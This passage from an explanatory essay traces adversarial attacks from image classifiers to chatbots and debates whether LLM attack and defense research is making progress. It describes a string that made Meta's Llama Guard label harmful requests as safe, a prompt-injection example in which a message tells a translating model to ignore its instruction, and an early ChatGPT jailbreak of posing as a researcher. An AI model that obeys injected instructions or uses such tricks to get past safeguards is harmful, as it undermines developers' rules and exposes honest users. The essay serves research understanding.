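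Kolter was more cautious about whether the new attacks mattered. He accepted that a chatbot's instructions for hot-wiring a car did little harm when similar instructions were already online. He worried more about models inside larger systems that process untrusted text, and gave the example of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. On the day Meta released it, his team found a string of text that made it label harmful requests as safe. Much of the work before 2022 had also attacked text classifiers, but developers could use this one to protect a chatbot.

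These accounts are useful but not independent. Carlini and Kolter both helped write the Gray Swan page, and the company benefits if customers take the threat seriously. All three were also written after chatbots had made the subject important, when it was easy to see mass use as what had been missing.

Before ChatGPT, Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 and Chen and colleagues in October 2022 mainly blamed researchers' assumptions about attackers. Chen and colleagues proposed detectors of spam, abuse and false information, but not chatbots, as more realistic targets. Some forecasters expected adversarial attacks to become common even without chatbots. In 2020, the consulting firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. But at the end of 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers used simple tactics.

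### The change in 2022

The release of InstructGPT in January 2022 made language models more useful to developers, but also easier to attack in plain English.

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022 through posts by Riley Goodside and Simon Willison. Suppose a developer tells a model to translate a user's message into French, and the message tells the model to ignore that instruction and print a joke. The model receives both instructions as text and may obey the second. The attacker doesn't need to compute gradients or disguise the message as a misspelled or reworded version of another.

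OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon found ways around its refusals. According to Carlini and colleagues, an early method was to claim to be a researcher studying harmful language models and ask for examples of what a model should never say.

Carlini and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. A malicious user tries to make the chatbot break its developer's rules. A malicious third party hides instructions in something an honest user asks the model to read, such as an email. Under Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the user can usually submit anything, while the third party may need text that doesn't arouse suspicion. Neither has to start from a correctly labeled sentence and preserve its meaning, so much of the dispute about synonym attacks no longer applied.

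### More realistic and harder to measure

The new attackers were more plausible, but success against them was harder to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models "is not making any progress". Researchers have to decide both which answers are harmful and which attacks count. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence may produce forbidden words without revealing a new weakness.

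Finding the worst failures has also become harder. Automatic attacks on image classifiers used to beat human attackers, but Rando and colleagues say that people still find worse failures in language models. Developers usually train chatbots on known attacks or add filters, but neither guarantees safety against new attacks. As with Perspective, a defense can score well by making the same mistakes as its grader, and companies may change a model without announcing it.

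Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They note that automatic attacks often fail even on undefended language models, so a low success rate may reflect a poor attack. They recommend testing each kind of harm separately and using open models that other researchers can examine.

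Rando and colleagues also consider more optimistic views. One is that the problems only seem harder because researchers have stopped studying artificial ones. Another is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved. That distinction matters most where a single failure could be disastrous. Making attacks slower or more expensive still helps against everyday abuse, and Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as the purpose of security in general. A successful attack is also easier to define for some prompt injections, because researchers can check whether an AI agent sent an email it shouldn't have.

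Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work but accept less precise demonstrations where the potential harm is clear. This partly reverses the position of Gilmer and colleagues, who objected in 2018 to a well-defined problem that did not reflect real attacks. Earlier research gives reason for caution about the new advice. Goodfellow and his coauthors had intended small pixel changes as a simple test problem and hoped that its solutions would work more widely, but Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best solutions did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack.
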